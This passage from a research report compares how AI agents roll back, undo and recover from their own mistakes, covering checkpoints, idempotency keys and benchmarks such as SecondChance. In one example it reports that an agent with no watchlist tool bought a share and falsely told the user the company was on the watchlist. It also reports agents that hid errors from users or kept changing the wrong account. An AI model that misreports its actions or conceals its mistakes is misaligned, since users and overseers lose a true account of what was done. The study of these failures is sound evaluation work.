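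The single step matters because a crash between making the charge and saving the key would leave a payment that the service can't recognise later. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related weakness in a draft protocol that counts money as spent before it sends the reply. In a mathematical model, the protocol counted the same payment twice when the reply was lost and the request was retried without a stable key. Another protocol requires the key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in the interface agents are most likely to use, the version for MCP, a standard way to connect agents to tools.

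Even a required key won't prevent a duplicate if the agent makes up a new key for the retry. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicates. In all ten trials where they restored the agent to a checkpoint from before a completed transfer, it wrote a new reference number and the bank paid twice. The bank never paid twice in ten trials without a restore.

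This is a small test of one model, so it doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' stronger claim that agents inevitably send a different request after a restore. But the same failure is likely to occur elsewhere because its cause is simple. Restoring the checkpoint removed the first reference number from the agent's context, while the bank's record of the transfer remained. Zheng and colleagues also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will take effect exactly once.

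The simplest protection is for the harness to create the key and store it where a rollback can't erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose also logging every irreversible call. If the restored agent asks for the same payment in different words, the system would return the logged result. If it asks for a different payment, the system would block the call until someone explicitly approves a new branch. They have not yet tested this. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a checkpoint system that also returns saved responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

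Lost replies also disrupt whole tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of the tool calls go wrong in a simulated shop, in some cases by carrying out the action and losing the reply. With Atomix, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying completed 16, while the saga and five other methods each completed at most two. Replay may be enough for ordinary recovery, but it sent 200 wrong emails in the other test.

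### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Claude Code and Visual Studio Code both save checkpoints automatically. According to their documentation, these cover much less than everything an agent can do.

| | Claude Code | Visual Studio Code |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a checkpoint | At each user prompt | Before each request |
| Can restore | Files that its editing tools changed, the conversation, or both | Workspace files and chat history together |
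| Leaves out | Changes by shell commands, most edits by subagents, most edits made outside the session, linked files | Terminal commands, network requests, deployments, external services |

(A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of the job.)

The gap for shell commands comes from how the checkpoints work. Anthropic's developer kit copies a file just before an editing tool changes it. The tool call specifies which file to copy, but a shell command can change files that aren't named in it. Neither product's checkpoints would cover a command like the ones described in the previous section that wiped whole drives. Anthropic's kit can, however, restore a file changed by a shell command if an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation.

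Checkpoints can also be too coarse. If one prompt in Claude Code leads to 50 good edits and one bad one, restoring to that prompt removes all 51. Visual Studio Code lets users undo individual edits they haven't accepted yet, but only if the agent made them with a tracked editing tool.

Old checkpoints are eventually deleted. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. The makers of both products tell users not to treat checkpoints as a replacement for Git, the version control system that most programmers use. Committing work to Git before a risky task gives the user a longer-lasting copy, although Git doesn't cover the database or the emails either.

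### Undoing before trying again

Undo can also help an agent succeed, since its next attempt doesn't have to start from the damage done by the last one. STRATUS measures damage with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. The agent can run up to 20 commands before STRATUS compares the severity score with its starting value. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, STRATUS undoes all the commands. In one example, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The agent can then try a different plan, with up to nine retries.

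Chen and colleagues tested what undo contributes on 13 simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Failures fixed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying alone fixed only one more failure. Undoing the failed repair before retrying fixed six more than retrying alone and took less time. With 13 problems, the size of the gain is uncertain, but this is good evidence that failed repairs can interfere with later ones.

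The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS fixed half of the benchmark's 18 failures, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight problems the injected fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected component, and a restart would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may need fewer retries.

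The safety guarantee depends on the undo being exact and on only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues assume exact undo in their proof but acknowledge that it is hard to achieve for application data and outside services.

### When the model writes the undo

STRATUS relies on undo operations that its developers prepared. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can write its own, in agents that change their own harness, for example by adding a tool or raising a time limit. For each change, the model writes code to save what the undo will need and code to perform the undo. The system tests both from many starting states, because the value to restore depends on the starting state.

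They deliberately damaged working undo code for 120 changes. When told the type of fault, the model repaired 114 of the 120. When it wrote new code without feedback, it succeeded in only 4.

A model then wrote changes and undo code for 600 new tasks. Of the 478 useful changes, 197 had undo code that failed the tests. The same repair method fixed none of these natural failures.

The contrast arose because the undo code could use only a fixed set of operations, and the researchers had built the 120 damaged cases so that those operations were enough. Even a program with access to the full earlier state could repair only 48 of the 197 natural failures with them. The set had no operation for restoring a file, for example, or for putting an item back in its place in an ordered list. With a larger set of operations, the model repaired 180 of the 197. In the 48 cases that the original set could handle,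 telling the model exactly which parts of the state were still wrong raised its repairs from 0 to 38.

So the 95% success rate on damaged code is weak evidence that the system can repair an agent's own mistakes, because those repairs may need an operation that nobody has provided. On 300 further tasks, testing the undo code from 20 starting states instead of 2 reduced false approvals from 16.8% to none, but it also reduced the share of tasks with a successful repair from 49.7% to 35.0%.

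Sah and colleagues also compared EvoUndo with snapshots. As in the example of the trip and the new meeting, the system had to undo one change but keep a later, legitimate one.

| Method | Later change in a different part of the harness | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
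| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot was bound to fail because it always erases later work, so the smaller snapshot is the more informative comparison. EvoUndo never succeeded where the smaller snapshot failed. When a developer can copy exactly what an action is about to change, copying it is better than having a model write undo code. Model-written undo code might be useful where copying is impossible, such as for an open network connection, but this comparison doesn't show that. The study also leaves out external services, so it doesn't show how to undo the flight or the email.

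### Should the agent remember the failure?

A rollback can restore the files, the conversation or both. The rewind menu in Anthropic's Claude Code offers all three options, while the file rewind in its developer kit leaves the conversation as it was.

If a system restores only the files, the failed attempt stays in the agent's context, and the agent can learn from it. But the agent may also repeat the failed actions it sees there, or build on a function that the rollback removed, because the context still describes the undone edits.

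Restoring both the files and the context to an earlier state makes them match again, but it also erases the record of the failure, so the agent has no reason to act differently. In Gumaan's experiment with a small model, deleting failed calls from the history made exact repeats much more common. Even if random sampling leads to a different attempt, the agent still doesn't know that the first one failed.

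Restoring only the conversation is useful when the files are fine but the discussion has gone off course. The agent may then repeat actions it no longer has a record of. This can also happen after a full restore if the checkpoint doesn't cover everything the agent affected, as in the trials where the simulated bank paid twice.

STRATUS doesn't show which choice is best, because its comparison varied whether the agent undid its changes to the cloud system, not what the agent remembered. It is probably best to restore both the system and the agent's memory, then add a short account of the failure. Visual Studio Code's guide recommends a similar approach, in which users check for completed actions outside the workspace and write down any errors or decisions worth keeping before they restore, then restate the task with the missing constraints.

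In the trip example, suppose the user keeps the flight and restores the calendar and the conversation to their starting state. The note could read: "The flight is booked and paid for, so do not book or charge again. The calendar entry is gone and needs adding. The itinerary went to the wrong Tom Berger, so ask which address to use." The harness should take the booking and payment details from its own log or from the airline and the bank, since the agent's account may be wrong.

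## How well do agents repair their own errors?

Most rollback methods work only if a developer has set them up in advance. Without one, the agent has to notice its mistakes and then repair them with its ordinary tools.

Task completion is a poor guide to whether an agent has repaired its error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 just after a mistake in a telecom customer-service task. They used 18 mistakes, each with a fix they had already run successfully. In 54 runs without help, GPT-5.5 completed the task 36 times but never fixed the mistake.

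A success test can miss damage outside the task, such as the wrong phone number left in the Bern customer's record. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs.

### Restarting agents just after a mistake

The errors in SecondChance are natural, meaning that agents made them while attempting ordinary tasks. Dokme and colleagues collected them in four steps:

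1. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at 487 tasks.
2. A program replayed the attempts and flagged changes that departed from a reference solution, such as a wrong value or an unwanted record. It found 1,886 candidates, some of them in successful attempts.
3. A fixed procedure selected from these without using any information about how models later recovered. An AI model flagged doubtful cases for individual review.
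4. For each of the 129 selected errors, the researchers saved the history and the state of the system immediately after the mistake.

Any model can continue from these 129 checkpoints. τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated telecom or banking customer, supplies 38 of them. Another 37 come from BFCL, where the agent carries out a fixed script of requests, and the other 54 come from AppWorld. Ten open-weight models ran all the checkpoints, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol ran only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran its checkpoints at four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs.

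Before testing any model on an error, the researchers also tried to determine whether it could be fixed. They ran a fix that worked for 57 errors (44%). For 15 (12%), they established from the environment's code that no available operation could restore the right state. It is unknown whether the remaining 57 (44%) can be fixed.

A repair counts as "impossible" here if the system cannot return to its exact earlier state. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it ordered one share and told the user that the company was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but not delete it, so this repair counts as impossible, although most users would probably accept a cancelled order and an honest explanation.

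### Correction is only part of recovery

Until now, "correction" has mostly meant a user's objection. In SecondChance it means that the agent has fixed the error. The study separates four results:

- *Correction*: the effect of the error is gone at the end of the run.
- *State repair*: the agent has corrected the error and has not damaged anything else it was supposed to protect.
- *Disclosure*: the agent has told the user about the error, either before or after fixing it.
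- *Complete recovery*: the agent has repaired the state and also completed the original task. If there is a user to talk to, it must also have disclosed the error, met the user's goal, made no false claims and followed the service policy.

In one telecom checkpoint, an agent has turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool reported success, so nothing in its reply suggests a mistake. A model that continues from here gets one of four levels of help:

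| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Only the ordinary history |
| Notified | "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." |
| Localized | The notice, plus the roaming call and its place in the conversation |
| Plan-assisted | All of this, plus what the call changed, a tested way to undo it, and when to involve the user |

The next table applies the scoring rules to some possible endings.

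| What the agent does next | Corrected at the end? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the customer's problem but leaves roaming on for the wrong line | No | Rejected |
| Turns roaming off for the wrong line, then turns it on again | No | Rejected |
| Turns it off and solves the problem, but never mentions the mistake | Yes | Rejected |
| Turns it off, admits the mistake and passes the unsolved problem to a human | Yes | Correction only |
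| Turns it off, solves the problem and then admits the mistake | Yes | Complete recovery |

Programs check the state, and a language model judges the conversation. Two of the researchers independently agreed with all 60 of the model's answers about ten test conversations, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from this checkpoint in two ways. When told only where the error was, it fixed the mistake and then reported it, using 14 model calls. When given a plan, it asked the customer before fixing the mistake and used 18 calls.

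Dokme and colleagues don't require an agent to ask before fixing an error, because the fix only restores the customer's own settings. In a repeated test on the 18 fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 20 of 54 unaided runs. It explained the error and obtained consent before fixing it in only nine of those 20, so counting only recoveries with consent would cut the total by more than half.

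### How often agents recovered

The table combines all 12 models. Each level of help has 1,437 runs because the researchers excluded three sets that they could not complete.

| Help | Runs that corrected the error | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 28 (1.9%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Notified | 33 (2.3%) | 27 (1.9%) |
| Localized | 33 (2.3%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Plan-assisted | 151 (10.5%) | 72 (5.0%) |

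GPT-6.1-sol did best by a wide margin, recovering completely in 16% of its unaided runs and 27% of its runs with a plan. It wasn't run on AppWorld, but that doesn't explain its lead. On the τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints alone, the best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, completed about 14% with a plan.

No agent could have scored 100%, because some of the errors had no fix. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 54% of the 37 errors in τ²-bench and BFCL that had a demonstrated fix. Six of the 12 models recovered from fewer than 10% of them. Across all three environments, 12 of the 57 errors known to be fixable were not corrected by any model in any run.

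Telling most models that they had made an error, or where it was, made almost no difference to how often they corrected it. Such a notice resembles a vague objection from a user, so this is some of the most direct evidence that agents can be told of an error and carry on regardless. The notice came from the researchers' harness, however, so this is not quite the same as ignoring a user. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception in τ²-bench, where it corrected 24% of the errors unaided, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan.

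Correcting an error often didn't lead to complete recovery. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-bench but met the user's goal in none of those runs. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 16 and recovered completely from 13.

Low rates of complete recovery partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. In a separate experiment, ten open-weight models started from 18 BFCL checkpoints, for a total of 180 runs with each kind of help:

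| What the model was given | Errors corrected at the end | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| A plan | 48 | 27 |
| A plan with the exact calls to make | 74 | 33 |
| An error that the harness had already fixed | 163 | 83 |

Even when the harness had fixed the error, fewer than half of the runs ended well. The same models had completed only 64 of 180 tasks when starting from the beginning. A model that can't do the task will rarely recover completely, so the correction rate is a better measure of repair alone. But even when given the exact calls, the models corrected fewer than half of the errors.

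The bottom row also shows that some models undid the harness's fix. This happened at least once in 20 of the 180 runs, even though the history included the call that had fixed the error. In the main study, agents with a plan corrected the error at some point in 168 runs and later undid the correction in 18 of them. Most fixes lasted, but these results are more direct evidence of short-lived fixes than the debates between language models described earlier, because these agents were changing stored data.

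These results come mostly from small and medium-sized open-weight models, and the hosted models are all from OpenAI. The large difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol on the same telecom errors suggests that results from one model may not carry over to the next. Most runs also continued from a history that another model had written, and a model might be better or worse at repairing its own mistakes.

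### What agents told the user

In runs without a plan on fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error 74% of the time. No other model in the main study did so in more than 6% of its runs, even when the harness had told it that there was an error or where it was. Users who weren't told would usually have had no reason to check for an error.

The plan told agents to explain the error, and six models then did so in more than 60% of runs. But gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of these runs and corrected it in none, while Qwen3-4B acknowledged it in 67% and corrected it in 17%. Acknowledging an error is still useful if the user can fix it.

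Some agents made further changes to the wrong phone line, such as turning roaming on again or buying data for it. gpt-oss-20b did this without correcting the error in 26% of its τ²-bench runs, and Llama-3.1-8B in 25%. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each further change was a mistake. No human has checked the automatic judgments about which agents acknowledged the error, so small differences between models should not be taken too seriously.

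### A study in which agents often recovered

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found much higher recovery rates. They examined 1,259 records of agents working without added help on desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 desktop errors (54.8%) and 66 of 201 web errors (32.8%). Half of the desktop recoveries whose length they could measure took two steps or fewer.

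The two studies mostly count different kinds of error. Every error in SecondChance left something in the system that needed repair. In an example from Duan and colleagues, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The mistake hadn't changed any records, so there was no damage to undo. Their study also counts switching uselessly between two product pages as an error, and the agent recovers by choosing a product.

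Repair also depends on whether the agent can see the error. An agent that clicks in the wrong place will often find evidence of the mistake in its next screenshot, whereas the roaming tool returned a success message. In the study by Duan and colleagues, when agents showed any sign of recognising an error, they typically did so about one step after making it.

Duan and colleagues also define recovery more loosely, counting any case where the error no longer obstructs the task, even if the agent got around it by another route. The agent doesn't have to recognise the error, tell anyone about it or finish the task. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, it gave no observable sign of having recognised the error.

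SecondChance's stricter requirements for complete recovery explain little of the gap, because only 1.9% of its unaided runs even corrected the error. The choice of models probably explains more, since the desktop agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, which are stronger than many of the open-weight models in SecondChance. GPT-6.1-sol, without a plan, corrected 43% of the τ²-bench and BFCL errors that had a demonstrated fix, which is much closer to the desktop figure.

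An overall recovery rate also depends on which errors the annotators count. If they record every misplaced click that an agent fixes immediately, the rate goes up without the agent getting any better at repairing serious damage. The lower web rate is also hard to interpret because the web agents used a different model, GPT-5, and different software. Their records also contained no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to confirm.

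Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error. When they recovered from only some errors, they completed 18.0%, about the same as the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none. This doesn't prove that full recovery caused the success, since easier tasks may make both more likely.

Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that encounters an easy type twice will probably recover both times even if it learns nothing from the first.

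### Three other ways to test recovery

Three benchmarks test recovery without a user in the conversation. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who developed EvoUndo, creates faults on purpose, chiefly by letting a change go through and then losing the reply. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restart agents after natural errors on a computer desktop, without warning them. Bu and colleagues call their benchmark GUI-RobustEval.

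| Study | Source of the errors | User to talk to | What it scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecondChance | Agents' own mistakes | In τ²-bench only | Correction, other damage, disclosure, task success and cost | Best model recovers from 16% unaided, 27% with a plan |
| *When to Intervene?* | Agents' own mistakes | No | Whether the error stops obstructing the task | 54.8% of desktop and 32.8% of web errors |
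| UndoBench | Faults added by researchers | No | Task success, with duplicate and missing changes | 83.5% success without a fault, 46.7% recovery after one |
| CUA-Recovery | Agents' own mistakes | No | Noticing the error, partial and full task success | At most 44.0% noticed and 25.5% completed |
| GUI-RobustEval | Agents' own mistakes | No | Noticing the error and task success | Success falls as agents take over later |

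#### Lost replies

Sah and colleagues ran each task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place. Their *conditional recovery success rate* counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the normal run succeeds

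Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs. Each normal run was paired with a run that had a fault. When the normal run succeeded, the run with the fault also succeeded 46.7% of the time (1,124 of 2,406). When the harness simply retried after an error, 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate change, such as a second charge.

Newer commercial models did not solve the problem. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1% of the relevant cases and GLM-5.2 in 21.9%. These rates reflect the software more than the models. When every service recognised repeated requests, the two models together recovered in 97.2% of cases, with no duplicates, compared with 33.2% in the standard version, where only some services did this.

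With these two models and simple retries, agents also recovered less often when the fault came just after a change (21.5% of cases) than when it came before any change (78.4%). Simple retries never worked when a fault interrupted a change with several parts. This last result comes from only four tasks, and the main tests used twelve, so the exact rates could change a lot with a different selection of tasks.

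#### Errors that surface later

Naturally occurring desktop errors can stay hidden for a long time. In CUA-Recovery, agents work across several applications, and a mistake in one can affect the work in another. Errors became evident a median of 17 steps after the agent made them, and 60% of those that became evident did so only at the final step.

Hu and colleagues had six agents take over from their own failed attempts, up to 25 steps after the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error most often (44.0%) when starting five steps after the mistake. GPT 5.5 had the highest success rate, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three runs when starting 20 steps after the mistake.

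Agents rarely succeeded even when they noticed the error. Across the six agents, an average of 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often identified a problem but then left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. This resembles the SecondChance runs in which models admitted an error but didn't fix it.

Hu and colleagues contrast these rates with much higher rates from a clean start, such as 85.0% for GPT 5.5 on the tasks they used to build the benchmark. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the error because the recovery tests over-represent hard tasks. Each test starts from a longer task that the agent had already failed.

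Their training experiment gives stronger support to the earlier suggestion that agents handle errors badly partly because their training contains too few examples of recovery. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on runs that recovered from errors and another on a similar amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The original model noticed 19.9% of the errors it inherited, compared with 35.2% after training on recoveries and 23.6% after training on successes. Complete recovery remained rare, at no more than 4.7% on the model's own failures. The experiment did not measure how often the models repeated failed calls.

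GUI-RobustEval has 1,216 cases but only tests recovery up to five steps after a mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. For GPT 5.1, the rate fell from 23.4% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues suggest that by then the system has moved further from the goal and that the mistaken history misleads the agent. They also found planning errors much harder to recover from than simple errors such as a misplaced click.

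#### Testing whether the state is really restored

These desktop benchmarks don't always show whether an agent has undone the damage or finished the task despite it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. They take an agent off course during a task it had completed before, let it try to return to the earlier state, and then replay the remaining actions from the successful run. The replay may fail if the agent has left a setting changed, even if the screen looks right.

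Agents rarely restored the state when they were left to continue with the task. Their success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers explicitly told them to restore the state and gave them information about the target. The plans in SecondChance also helped much more than a notice did. Some agents can evidently make repairs that they don't attempt unprompted, so a harness may get better results by assigning repair as a separate job than by only reporting an error.

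### What a full test would measure

A full test would combine at least five measures, because an agent can do well on any one of them and still recover badly.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of corrections | Share of valid user objections after which the agent changes course, minus the share of matched runs in which it does so without an objection | An agent that accepts every objection scores well |
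| Repeat rate | Share of failed calls that the agent repeats when a retry can't help | An agent that gives up at once scores perfectly |
| Damage repaired | Share of errors with a known fix whose effects are gone at the end, with no new damage | It doesn't show whether the user knows what happened |
| Honest disclosure | Share of runs containing an error in which the agent describes the error and its current state accurately | An agent can admit everything and repair nothing |
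| Cost | Model calls, money and user messages across all runs, divided by the number of complete recoveries | It doesn't include the harm from errors that remain |

SecondChance covers the last three reasonably well. It doesn't count repeated failed calls, and its notices are always true and never come from the user. A full test would add a simulated user whose objections are sometimes wrong.

Every checkpoint in SecondChance contains an error, so the results don't show how often an agent would "repair" something that was already right. Measuring that would also require runs without errors. Unnecessary repairs could overwrite good data, much as they made correct answers wrong in VRR-Stop's mathematics tests.

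Errors that nobody can reverse should be scored separately. After making one, an agent can still stop, tell the user and offset some of the harm, and a score that leaves these errors out would not measure whether it does. Counting them as failed repairs would penalize the agent for lacking an undo function that only the tool's developer could have provided.

The number of model calls needed for a recovery should include the calls made in failed runs. On the 37 fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, the models differed fairly little in calls per run, with a typical plan-assisted run taking between 7 and 12. But with failed runs included, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls for each complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. The two models made almost the same total number of calls, but GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely 20 times and Llama-3.3-70B only once.
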